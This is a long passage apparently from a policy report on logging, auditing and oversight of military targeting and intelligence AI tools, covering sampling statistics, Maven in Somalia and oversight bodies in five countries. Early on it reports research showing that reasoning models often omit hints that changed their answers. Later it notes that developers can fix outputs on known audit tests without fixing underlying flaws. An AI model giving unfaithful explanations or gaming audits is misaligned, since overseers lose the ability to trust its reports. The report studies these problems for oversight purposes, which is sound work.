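Records for language models need to be longer because the answer can depend on the user's question, standing instructions that the user never sees, earlier messages in the conversation and any documents the software retrieved. The log should contain all of these and the exact answer, since the model may answer differently if asked again.

A language model's explanation of its recommendation may be wrong about what produced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed a model's choice, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently, but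 an investigator would need evidence of that before relying on their explanations.

Suppose a model recommends placing a man under surveillance and cites his travel as the reason, but the documents it retrieved also include an informant's accusation. A tester can run the question 20 times with the accusation and 20 times without it. If the model recommends surveillance 18 times with the accusation and three times without it, the accusation probably mattered a lot, even though the model didn't cite it. The agency can run this test only if it has kept the full input and can still run the same model, and its access to that model may depend on the supplier.

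The analyst's own reasons should go in a separate entry. If analysts can paste the model's explanation into the box for their justification, the file will appear to contain a human judgment when nobody made one. The software can mark pasted text, but it cannot detect whether an analyst who retyped the explanation also agreed with it.

### Objections to detailed logs

Commanders reasonably worry that an enemy could capture the log. It may identify informants and show where the sensors are, and an enemy who learned the nomination threshold could work out how much camouflage is enough. A unit near the front can reduce this risk by encrypting each entry with a key that cannot decrypt it, sending the entries to the rear and deleting its own copies once they arrive. When communications fail, the encrypted entries have to stay on site until the link returns. A central archive is also a more valuable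 target for hackers, so the force has to protect it at least as well as the targeting system.

Text records of decisions take up little storage. If a corps reached the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour and kept it up all year, it would make 8.76 million decisions. At 20 kilobytes each, the log would take up about 175 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Ten minutes of modest-quality drone footage takes up about 375 megabytes, so saving that much for every decision would require about 3.3 million gigabytes a year. A force could keep the footage for every strike and for a random sample of other decisions, and delete the rest after a fixed period.

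Another objection is that operators who know the system is timing them will become too cautious, and that hesitation can also lead to deaths. The experiments on accountability give this fear only limited support, but none measured what happens when a missed launcher fires on one's own troops, so they cannot rule out harmful delay.

A more likely problem is that people will adapt to whatever the log measures. If a unit disciplines anyone who approves a target in less than a minute, operators will keep the file open just long enough to avoid discipline. Viewing times are more useful for redesigning a screen or a shift pattern than for judging an individual. Operators who fear the log may also move their discussions to the telephone, and the log will then not show how they reached the decision.

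Soldiers may object most strongly to the use of logs against them in court. The logs most clearly record the person who clicked "approve", and may contain nothing about the general who demanded faster targeting. In the example, a prosecutor could quote the 40 seconds and ignore the rest. But the same file also shows the lower threshold and the missing tanker score, which would help to defend the operator. Without it, the operator would have to rely on memory in court, perhaps against the word of a superior.

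Civil aviation faces a similar conflict. International rules restrict the use of cockpit voice recordings outside safety investigations so that pilots will accept being recorded, but a competent authority may release a recording if it decides that the benefit outweighs the harm. Armed forces could adopt similar rules, but they could not promise immunity, because the Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for and prosecute people suspected of the gravest war crimes. The rules could replace operators' names with code numbers in the files that routine reviewers see, and require prosecutors to get a judge's order to open the full file.

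## Auditing outputs in bulk

A complete file can show why one strike went wrong, but not how often the same thing happens. To find that out, someone has to audit the tool by checking a set of past outputs and decisions against a stated standard. Researchers have borrowed much of the method, and evidence on who should do the audits, from other fields.

### Lessons from other kinds of audit

*Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, 2021) proposes a system modelled on financial auditing. Outside auditors would check each AI system against rules with yes-or-no answers, using a prior risk assessment and a record of the system's actions like the one kept by an aircraft's flight recorder. The proposal concerns systems that act automatically on their own decisions, but the same record-keeping would suit a tool that advises people. The yes-or-no rules would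 be harder to apply to such a tool, because an auditor can easily say whether a force keeps logs, but can say whether a 4% error rate is acceptable only if someone has set a limit.

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked at how audits work in fields such as finance, pollution control and health care. They warn that an outside audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from an internal one if the audited organisation chooses and pays the auditor and controls what the auditor sees. In a two-year randomised trial they cite, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a central fund rather than by the firms they audited. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. Patients at English hospitals noticed cleaner wards during inspection periods.

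These findings suggest that, for a targeting tool, a body outside the ministry should choose and pay the auditors, rotate them between units, and pick the cases without warning. Raji and colleagues describe the evidence for rotation as mixed, because a new auditor needs time to learn how an organisation works. Rotation would be harder still in military work, where few people hold the necessary clearances.

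### The standard and the set of decisions

An audit of the hypothetical launcher-finding tool might use one standard for results and another for procedure. The results standard could require that at least 95% of the vehicles officers approved as targets were launchers, and the procedural standard that staff had a second source for each vehicle. A unit can follow the procedure and still hit a water tanker, or ignore it and identify launchers correctly by luck.

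The auditor should fix these standards before seeing any results. According to Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine, about two weeks into the war in Gaza, Israeli intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found that Lavender was 90% accurate in identifying people affiliated with Hamas, and the army then authorised its sweeping use. Israel's military denies using AI to identify militants. If the account is right, the army did audit the tool's output, and a random sample was a sensible way to do it. But a sample can only show roughly how many names are wrong, not whether one wrong name in ten is tolerable on a list of people to kill.

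The auditor then needs a list of every decision in the period, including recommendations that operators refused and images in which the tool flagged nothing. Even finding out which strikes involved AI can be hard. In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in one night. According to Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, US Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven's algorithms had helped identify them. But Central Command later said it "did not know", according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). If a force doesn't know which strikes used the tool, an auditor has no list to sample from.

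The auditor should draw cases from the list at random, and only after the unit has closed its log. A unit that knew the cases in advance could tidy up only those files.

### How many cases to check

Suppose 1% of a tool's outputs are wrong. The chance that a randomly chosen output is right is 0.99, and the chance that *n* of them are all right is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. For an error rate *p*, an auditor who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one error therefore needs:

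1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≥ 0.95, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

At an error rate of 1%, this takes 299 cases. At 0.1%, it takes 2,995.

The testers' 3 ÷ *n* rule for a sample with no errors comes from the same equation. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* as roughly 3 ÷ *n*, because −ln 0.05 is about 3.

If the sample does contain errors, the auditor can estimate the error rate with a margin of about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). For a sample of 300 with 10% errors, the margin is 3.4 percentage points either way. On a list of 37,000 names, that would mean between about 2,400 and 5,000 wrong names. A few hundred cases were therefore enough for a useful estimate of Lavender's accuracy, provided the staff could tell who belonged to Hamas.

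These formulas assume that errors are independent, which they often aren't. If a model mistakes one farm's irrigation pipes for launchers, it may produce ten wrong nominations from a single image. When cases come in clusters of *m*, the sample is worth only:

Effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* measures how alike the cases in a cluster are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If an auditor checks 300 nominations, ten from each of 30 images, and *ρ* is 0.2, the sample provides about as much information as 107 independent cases. If the auditor finds no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 3%. Checking one nomination from each of 300 images would avoid the problem.

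A simple random sample also gives little information about small, dangerous groups. Suppose the tool makes 10,000 nominations, 9,000 in open country and 1,000 in villages. A random sample of 400 would include only about 40 from villages. The auditor could instead check 200 from each group. If four of the 200 in open country are wrong (2%) and 40 of the 200 in villages are wrong (20%), the auditor has to weight each group by its real size:

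Overall error rate = (0.9 × 2%) + (0.1 × 20%) = 3.8%

Dividing 44 errors by 400 cases would give 11%, which is almost three times too high. The village estimate now has a margin of 5.5 points; with 40 cases it would have been about 12 points.

Complaints can help auditors decide which groups of cases are risky. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which complaints about nursing homes predicted the homes' later inspection results. But they note that people in poor neighbourhoods complain less about some problems. A family in enemy-controlled territory may have no way to complain at all. The auditor should therefore review some cases from every group, including groups that nobody has complained about.

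Checking the sampled cases takes the most work. Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). A sample of 299 would be about 2% of those strikes. If each case took four hours to check, one investigator would need 30 working weeks for that sample and about six years for a sample of 2,995.

### People and places nobody checked

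The hardest problem in an audit is finding out which outputs were wrong. Suppose a tool flags 1,000 people, and analysts investigate the 300 with the highest scores and confirm that 240 are couriers. The agency could report a precision of 80%, but nobody has investigated the other 700. The tool's precision could be anywhere from 24%, if none of them is a courier, to 94%, if all of them are. The 80% figure probably overstates its precision, because the analysts started with the highest scores. Investigating even 100 of the remaining 700 at random would narrow the range considerably.

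People whom the tool didn't flag are harder to study. In the earlier example of a million people, the tool missed 1,000 targets among the 981,100 people it didn't flag. A random sample of 2,995 of those unflagged people would contain about three targets. To find those three, the agency would have to investigate nearly 3,000 people it had no reason to suspect, which would be seriously intrusive and might well be unlawful. Searching satellite images is much less intrusive, so auditors can ask experienced analysts to look for launchers in a sample of images that the tool didn't flag.

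After a strike, much of the evidence may be gone, and the attacking force usually keeps the official record of who died. The Intercept (2019) obtained a document showing that US Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia in 2018 and judged two of them credible. The document and a former commander's remarks suggested that the command might be classifying all military-aged men killed in airstrikes as combatants. If an auditor adopted that rule and the tool wrongly flagged a man of that age, the flag would count as correct once an airstrike killed him.

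Official investigations often lack evidence from the scene. Somaliland Current cites an analysis of 228 US military investigations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. Investigators inspected the site in only 16% of them and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5%. An auditor should therefore note how investigators established each fact, and count unverified cases separately instead of treating them as correct.

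Official findings can also arrive late. In an August 2026 report, the US Defense Department accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). An audit that closed at the end of 2025 would have missed this finding.

### What auditors can measure without ground truth

Auditors can still learn a good deal about how people use a tool when they don't know which outputs were right.

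The override rate (the share of recommendations that operators reject) is ambiguous by itself but more informative when compared across operators. Suppose ten operators each receive 400 recommendations, allocated at random. If nine reject about 30 each and the tenth rejects two, the quality of the tool can't explain the difference.

Time per approval can show that some checks didn't happen. If the rules require operators to watch a 45-second drone clip, and 30% of approvals take less than 45 seconds, the operators in those cases didn't watch the whole clip at normal speed.

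An auditor can also ask a second reviewer to judge the same evidence without seeing the tool's output or the first decision. Suppose the operators approved 160 of 200 vehicles as launchers and the blind reviewers approved 120, with both approving 110 and both rejecting 30. They agree on 140 cases, or 70%. But people who approved at those rates by chance would still agree 56% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

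Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.56) ÷ 0.44 ≈ 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.32 is poor. There were also at least 60 mistakes, because each vehicle either is a launcher or isn't, and one side must be wrong in each of the 60 disputed cases, even if nobody learns which. The total may be higher, since both sides may be wrong in some cases where they agree. This reasoning doesn't work for proportionality, on which competent reviewers can reasonably differ.

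An auditor can also run old inputs through the model version named in the log and compare the results with the logged ones. If 15 of 5,000 results don't match, the log or the version history may be wrong in those cases, though with a language model some mismatches are normal variation. Rerunning the inputs with a different threshold shows how many nominations depended on the commander's choice of threshold, but not how many of those nominations were right.

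### Sorting the errors and following up

The auditor should trace each error to its cause, because an overall error rate doesn't show what to repair. Suppose that of the 40 wrong village nominations, the model misread the image in 22, the image was out of date in ten, and an operator entered the wrong coordinates in eight. Retraining the model could fix at most 22 of them. The auditor should also record whether the operator caught each error and what harm followed, to distinguish near misses from wrong nominations that somebody approved and that may have killed people.

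The audit report should give the sample size, the margin of error and the number of cases that the auditor couldn't verify. It should also go to someone who has to act on it by a fixed date. Hudson points out that no US rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public accounting after grave harm to civilians. A bad audit result may therefore lead to no action.

An auditor needs another sample to check whether a repair worked. If retraining halves the village error rate from 20% to 10%, the auditor needs about 200 cases from before the change and 200 from after for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With 40 cases from each period, the auditor would usually miss it.

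### Outputs, logs and the model

How much an audit can explain depends on what the auditor is allowed to see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and read its outputs. White-box access also covers the system's inner workings, including its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). "Outside-the-box" access covers material such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor who receives only a list of past outputs has less access than any of these kinds provides.

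| What the auditor has | What the auditor can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Past outputs alone | How often and where the tool was wrong, if ground truth exists | What the operator saw, and why the tool erred |
| Logs as well | Whether errors follow a new version, a changed setting or a busy shift | Whether a different input would have changed the output |
| Freedom to query the model | Which details of an image change the output | Rare failures that nobody thinks to test |
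| The model's inner workings and development records | Hidden weaknesses and gaps in the training data | Decisions that nobody wrote down |

The model got 22 village nominations wrong. The outputs show the auditor only that it makes mistakes on villages. The logs might show that 18 of the 22 errors came after an update. An auditor able to query the model could cover a tin roof in one of the images and see the score fall from 82% to 31%. The training records might then show that the developers had used almost no images of villages with tin roofs.

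*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on evidence in AI auditing, treats black-box access as the minimum and argues that it provides concrete evidence about the particular system under audit, however that system works internally. Casper and colleagues don't dispute that such access is useful, but they argue that there are far too many possible inputs to test, and that developers who know the tests can correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors with access to a model's inner workings can search for failures much more efficiently. The two positions are compatible, and an auditor of a targeting tool would do well to ask for logs and query access first, since many faults lie in settings and working practices.

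In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance based on the access auditors have. They designed these for companies that build the most capable AI models, but the levels also help in judging how far to trust a military audit. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks querying a system and reading selected documents. They can find obvious failures, but they take the company's statements largely on trust and can't detect deliberate concealment. At the next level, they spend months repeating some of the company's tests and confirming that they are examining the model in use, among other work. The top two levels, which aim to rule out deception, weren't yet feasible when the paper came out in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse automatically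 once those assumptions no longer hold.

### Project Maven in Somalia

In November 2026, The Intercept and Airwars published an attempt to audit Maven without access to the software, its logs or a list of the strikes in which US forces had used it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compared strikes and deaths in the two years before Maven reached Somalia with those in the two years after. The arrival date, December 2017, comes from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and the figures come from Airwars' records. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019.

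The study's figures are in the first three rows of the table, and the last row follows from them.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for about 19 of the 79 deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153). These numbers are small, and the 95% range for the change runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17, so chance could explain the increase.

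The counts also depend on which strikes are included. On its archived Somalia page, Airwars estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 from strikes that US forces declared or probably carried out. The study's two minimums total 104 for just four years, which is above Airwars' lower estimate for the whole campaign. This may be because the study included strikes with weaker evidence of US involvement.

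Even a clear rise in harm would not show that Maven caused it, because the rules for strikes changed at about the same time. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let lower-level commanders approve strikes. The stricter rules covered about 15 of the 24 months in the "before" period and none of the "after" period.

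Strikes in Somalia were already increasing before Maven arrived there near the end of 2017. Airwars recorded 19 in 2016, according to The War Horse, and Amnesty International counted at least 35 in 2017, according to the Mail & Guardian, though the two groups may count differently.

Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and writes that AI's role is almost impossible to establish because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used it. He makes the narrower claim that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is fair, but these data could hardly have shown an improvement. The total would still have risen if looser rules had led to more civilian deaths than better detection prevented.

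The Pentagon could run a much better comparison if it has recorded which strikes used Maven. Auditors could compare strikes with and without the tool in the same months and under the same rules. They would still have to check whether commanders used Maven for the more difficult targets, which might make the tool look worse than it was.

Shabibi's article includes no reply from the Pentagon. A spokesperson for Palantir, Maven's main contractor, said its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the article reports no figures from the company to support this. In an earlier dispute over civilian deaths in Somalia, Africa Command told Amnesty that the group's findings did not appear likely because of contrary intelligence it could not disclose.

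Outsiders now have even less official information to compare with local reports. Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). The command had counted 104 strikes in 2026 by the end of November, already more than two-thirds of the number in the study's two-year "after" period.

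## Inspectorates and courts that oversee intelligence agencies

Airwars and The Intercept had to study Maven without its logs or a list of its strikes. Intelligence inspectorates have much more access because the law lets their staff read secret files. Some countries also require a judge or an independent board to approve the most intrusive operations in advance. But legislators designed most of these powers around data collection, whereas agencies often use AI tools later, on data they already hold.

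### Overseers in five countries

Britain combines approval and inspection in the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). The Netherlands divides them between a review board (TIB) and an inspectorate (CTIVD). Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security (IGIS) and the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) investigate agencies but do not approve operations.

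| Body | Approval before use | Access | Technical expertise | Binding decisions | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCO | Approves the most intrusive warrants | Right to information and to help with using agencies' systems | Outside experts join some inspections | Can refuse a warrant; inspections mostly produce recommendations | Annual report, from which the prime minister can withhold parts |
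| TIB | Reviews ministers' permissions | Mainly the agency's written request | One of three members can be a technical expert | Yes | Annual report |
| CTIVD | None | Direct access to systems | Own technical staff | On complaints and, since 2024, some operations | Public reports, sometimes with secret annexes |
| NSIRA | None | Almost everything except cabinet secrets | Own technical staff | No | Edited reports |
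| IGIS | None | Can enter premises and compel evidence | Uses no AI in its own oversight work | No | Mostly summaries |
| PCLOB | None | Right to agency records on counter-terrorism | Lost its computer scientist in 2025 | No | Reports, but too few members to finalise recommendations |

Even an overseer with a right of access can be refused documents. In 2023 the British foreign secretary refused to show the commissioner certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). The commissioner challenged the decision and got the documents in September 2024. An agency's answers can also be wrong. After the High Court found in 2025 that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had given false evidence about an agent known as X, IPCO's deputy commissioner led an independent investigation. He submitted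 his report to the prime minister in July 2026, according to IPCO's *Sir John Goldring Retires as Deputy Investigatory Powers Commissioner* (2026).

Funding is another weak point. The home secretary, who signs many of the warrants that IPCO reviews, also sets its budget. The allocation for 2025/26 was £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before. In October 2024 the office had already gone from 15 judicial commissioners working 90 days a year each to 13 working 80, which cut judges' time by 23%. IPCO says this did not reduce its service on authorisations, but that further cuts could make inspections less frequent or less thorough.

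The American board is in much worse condition. In January 2025 the White House dismissed its three Democratic members, including the computer scientist Edward Felten. One seat was already empty, so only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained, and the board needs three members to start an inquiry or finalise recommendations, as The Record reported. A judge ruled in May that the dismissals of Felten and Travis LeBlanc were illegal, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). In July the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended that ruling.

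The main question in the appeal is whether Congress restricted the president's power to remove members of the privacy board at all. The court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court had decided a similar case about the Federal Trade Commission (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). The Supreme Court's decision ended removal protections for independent agencies, according to Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026). The privacy board's case still appeared open in mid-November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to side with the members.

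The board's staff can still write reports. In April 2026 they published one on Section 702, a law that lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. The report largely praised the programme, and civil-liberties groups questioned its validity because the board had only one member, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The board held a public forum on AI in counter-terrorism in 2024. It could not now open a formal inquiry into the subject, though it still has the legal right to see the records.

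### How Britain's double lock works

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires two approvals for the agencies' most intrusive warrants, an arrangement known as the double lock.

1. The agency applies to a minister, explaining why it needs the warrant and why the intrusion would be proportionate.
2. The minister decides personally whether to issue the warrant.
3. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, reviews the minister's conclusions. The commissioner applies the principles of judicial review, which means asking whether the minister reached a lawful and reasonable decision, with due care for privacy, rather than deciding the whole matter afresh.
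4. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the head of IPCO to reconsider. If the head also refuses, the warrant cannot go ahead.

In an emergency the agency can begin once the minister has signed, but a commissioner must review the warrant within three working days.

IPCO's figures for 2024 include 6,543 warrants for interception, hacking and bulk data, some of them for the police. Commissioners refused ten, or about one in 650. They asked for clarification in 93 cases of all kinds, and in most of these the applicant then supplied enough information or revised the application. The low refusal rate could mean that the applications are good or that commissioners defer to the applicants, just as an operator who accepts nearly every recommendation from an AI tool may have a good tool or may be deferring to it. A blind second review of some old applications would help IPCO tell whether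 commissioners are too deferential.

The commissioner also depends on what the agency says about its own systems. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance, ruled that MI5 had unlawfully held data for years without proper controls on storing and deleting it. MI5 did not tell IPCO until 2019, although some of its staff had known about the problem long before. In the meantime, a minister and a commissioner had carefully read each warrant application, but neither could see MI5's servers, and they approved warrants based on assurances that were wrong.

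### A model applied to data already held

Suppose an agency obtains a warrant to keep a large set of travel records. Its engineers later train a model on the records to score how closely each traveller resembles a known courier. The agency can now single out thousands of people whom no analyst had reason to look up, without having collected any new data.

The double lock covers part of this. A British bulk warrant lists the "operational purposes" for which staff may examine the data. But according to IPCO, the agencies rely on all the listed purposes in the vast majority of their bulk warrants and have never applied to modify one. A new model for finding terrorists will probably fit a purpose already on the list, so a commissioner may not hear of it until the warrant is up for renewal or an inspector finds it. IPCO has discussed making the purposes more specific, though it accepts that a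 general list may help agencies respond quickly to a crisis.

New Zealand's law has the same gap. Horsley (2026), the country's inspector-general, writes in *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* that whether AI is lawful depends on what the agency does with it. Covert surveillance of a private place requires a warrant with or without AI, and the warrant authorises the intrusion, "not the use of AI as such". An agency needs no authorisation to test a tool on dummy data.

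In 2024 Britain created a lighter regime for datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. The government suggested in its draft code that using a dataset to build and test machine-learning models could be relevant to whether it qualifies. IPCO agreed, but warned that this use might count against the lighter regime, depending on the model's purpose. Public photographs, for instance, may seem harmless, but using them to train a face-recognition system could intrude on people's privacy.

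Agencies can also search datasets held by others, such as companies. Since April 2025 British agencies have needed a double-locked warrant for this, but IPCO expects that auditing the searches will often be technically impossible or highly undesirable. An inspector could check the searches if they left a record on the company's computers, but agencies do not want to leave one because it would show whom they are interested in.

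Legislators can extend prior approval to analysis. The Dutch intelligence law of 2017 requires agencies to get a minister's permission, which the TIB reviews, before they use automated analysis of bulk-intercepted metadata to identify people or organisations. In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the rules for searching data collected under Section 702. After Section 702 lapsed in 2026, the court kept its authority over orders still in effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*.

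As with legal reviews of targeting tools, judges could require new approval only for major changes, such as a model starting to score people individually, and leave oversight of routine retraining to inspectors.

### Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom

In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights decided a case that the campaign group Big Brother Watch and others had brought against Britain's earlier system of bulk interception. The court accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but held that the old system violated the rights to privacy and freedom of expression. It divided the process into four stages and held that the interference with privacy grows from each one to the next:

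1. The agency intercepts communications and stores them for a time.
2. Software searches them using selectors, such as email addresses, or more complex queries.
3. Analysts examine what the software has selected.
4. The agency keeps and uses the results, and may share them.

The court required "end-to-end safeguards". An agency must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage, an independent body must authorise the operation at the outset, and independent supervisors must be able to review it as it runs and afterwards. Britain's old system had three basic faults: a minister alone authorised warrants, applications did not describe the categories of selectors, and staff could use a selector linked to an identifiable person without prior internal approval.

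The double lock, introduced after the events in the case, addresses the first fault. The other two are harder to translate to AI, which the court did not rule on. A model that scores people performs the second stage, but nobody can list its selectors in advance because it may combine hundreds of weak signals. An application could instead describe whom the model looks for, what data it uses and how many innocent people it is likely to flag. Because the model connects a score to a person only after it has run, internal approval would have to come after the flag but before an analyst opens that person's messages.

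Time limits on storing intercepted messages may also need to cover models trained on them. Such a model can retain traces of the messages after the agency deletes the originals, so an inspector who checks only the database could wrongly conclude that the material is gone.

### Searching the agencies' logs

Supervising the later stages means finding out what staff did with the data, and there are too many searches to read one by one. Inspectors can use software to pick out the suspicious ones. Suppose an agency's analysts and models search its databases 500,000 times in a year. An inspector with a copy of the log could look for:

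- searches made after a permission had expired;
- searches of a dataset by people who had no current role in the relevant investigation;
- thousands of searches with an identical, pasted justification;
- runs of a model on data that the warrant did not allow it to use.

These matches alone do not establish a problem, because a pasted justification may be accurate every time it is used. Inspectors still have to read a sample. It helps if they write and run the search themselves, because an agency that does it for them could leave out a system, even by accident.

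IPCO began inspecting some law-enforcement records remotely in early 2025. It expects the technology to let inspectors review several organisations at once, which should make shared faults easier to spot. It has also improved the tools its staff use to search their own system of applications for communications data (records of who contacted whom, when and how). IPCO's published example concerns police records, and searching an intelligence agency's model runs would need deeper access.

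The search also fails if the records are poor. In 2026 the CTIVD reported on how the two Dutch intelligence services handle bulk datasets. Ministers accepted most of its recommendations in whole or in part, according to the Dutch government's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026). In a later reply to parliament, the government traced many of the findings to weaknesses in technical management, data management and internal checks on who had access to which data. An agency with those weaknesses may be unable to say which records went into a model.

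AIVD's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie op CTIVD-rapport nr. 85 over de toepassing van het filterkader* (2026) explains that the CTIVD has since examined how the services filter bulk-intercepted traffic, in the first of three studies of that process. Filtering matters for AI because it determines which data reach any later model.

A temporary law in force since July 2024 has also given the CTIVD more power. In some investigations, it replaces the TIB's prior check with ongoing supervision by the CTIVD. The CTIVD can order a service to stop, subject to appeal to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. Ongoing supervision suits changing software better than a single decision at the start, provided the supervisor has enough staff. The Dutch government's *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2025), an early evaluation of the law, came with separate findings from both watchdogs.

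### The inspectorates' own work on AI

Horsley's public summary from June 2026 concludes that the two New Zealand agencies he examined had approached AI cautiously. Neither had let AI make decisions or relied on its outputs to make them. They used it to speed up work such as sorting large or messy sets of data for human analysis. Their caution is reassuring, but the sorting also determines which data the analysts never read.

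He also found that guidance on AI tools was scattered across the agencies' document systems and that some documents did not explain the risks well. He wants each tool to have one authoritative and current source of information. Otherwise, an inspector investigating a disputed output would first have to work out which instructions applied.

In Britain, IPCO (2025) says it mainly wants to know whether AI lets authorities investigate more people, and how it changes the intrusion on those people and on bystanders. Its inspectors now ask about any AI that supports warrant applications, carries out authorised activity, analyses the resulting data or manages its storage and deletion. Their questions extend to AI features in ordinary office software, which an agency might not think to mention.

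The Technology Advisory Panel of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) has six members, whom Computer Weekly describes as academics, former spies and technical experts. In 2024, members joined inspections at Britain's three main intelligence agencies, MI5, SIS and GCHQ. The panel's *AI Assessment Framework* sets out questions, organised by stage of development, for judging how far a model intrudes on privacy. The questions have no right or wrong answers and are not IPCO policy, so an agency cannot fail the assessment.

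Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) is reviewing how national-security bodies use and govern AI. Its website listed the review as in progress in December 2025 (NSIRA, *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security (IGIS) has published a report of a preliminary inquiry into AI, although secrecy usually limits the office to publishing unclassified summaries. IGIS does not use AI in its own oversight work but began exploring possible uses in 2026 (IGIS, 2026). The UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) began exploring uses of AI in its oversight work in late 2024 and says it will keep a human in the loop.

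Agencies argue that existing oversight covers AI. GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, made a similar argument in a 2021 paper on AI ethics, which placed its use of AI within the existing tests of necessity and proportionality. The reasoning is that the law regulates the intrusion, so one that would be unlawful for a human analyst is also unlawful for a machine, and inspectors may open the files in either case. A separate permit for AI could also delay a harmless translation tool as much as a dangerous scoring model.

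The inspectorates accept much of this. IPCO added AI to its inspections without waiting for a new law, and Horsley reviewed it under an act that does not mention it. They are less confident that they can keep up. IPCO lists AI among its new challenges at a time when its resources have fallen, and Horsley calls it "critical" to build procedures for independent oversight while adoption is at an early stage. In a 2023 report published by the UK government, an independent reviewer recommended leaving Britain's central safeguards intact for now, but expected changes in threats and technology, including AI, to require a completely new act for the 2030s.

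Privacy International's *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* argues that the British regime remains ambiguous and risks continued breaches of the right to privacy. The agencies seem right that inspectors already have the legal right to examine most AI tools. But that right does not guarantee inspectors the engineers, logs and time they need, or ensure that they learn of new models.

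### Data and outputs that leave the agency

An inspectorate's powers normally stop at the border, but agencies often share intelligence across it. GCHQ receives reports from foreign partners that may contain confidential or legally privileged material, such as a suspect's conversations with a lawyer. If GCHQ obtained the same material under its own warrant, it would have to notify a judicial commissioner or seek approval. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office has no legal remit over GCHQ's receipt of these reports. GCHQ refers them to the office voluntarily, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner has asked the government to make this a legal duty.

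European human-rights law covers the gap unevenly. In Big Brother Watch, the court found no violation in the way Britain received intelligence from foreign agencies. In Centrum för rättvisa v Sweden, decided the same day, the court faulted Swedish law for, among other things, not requiring agencies to consider people's privacy before sending material abroad.

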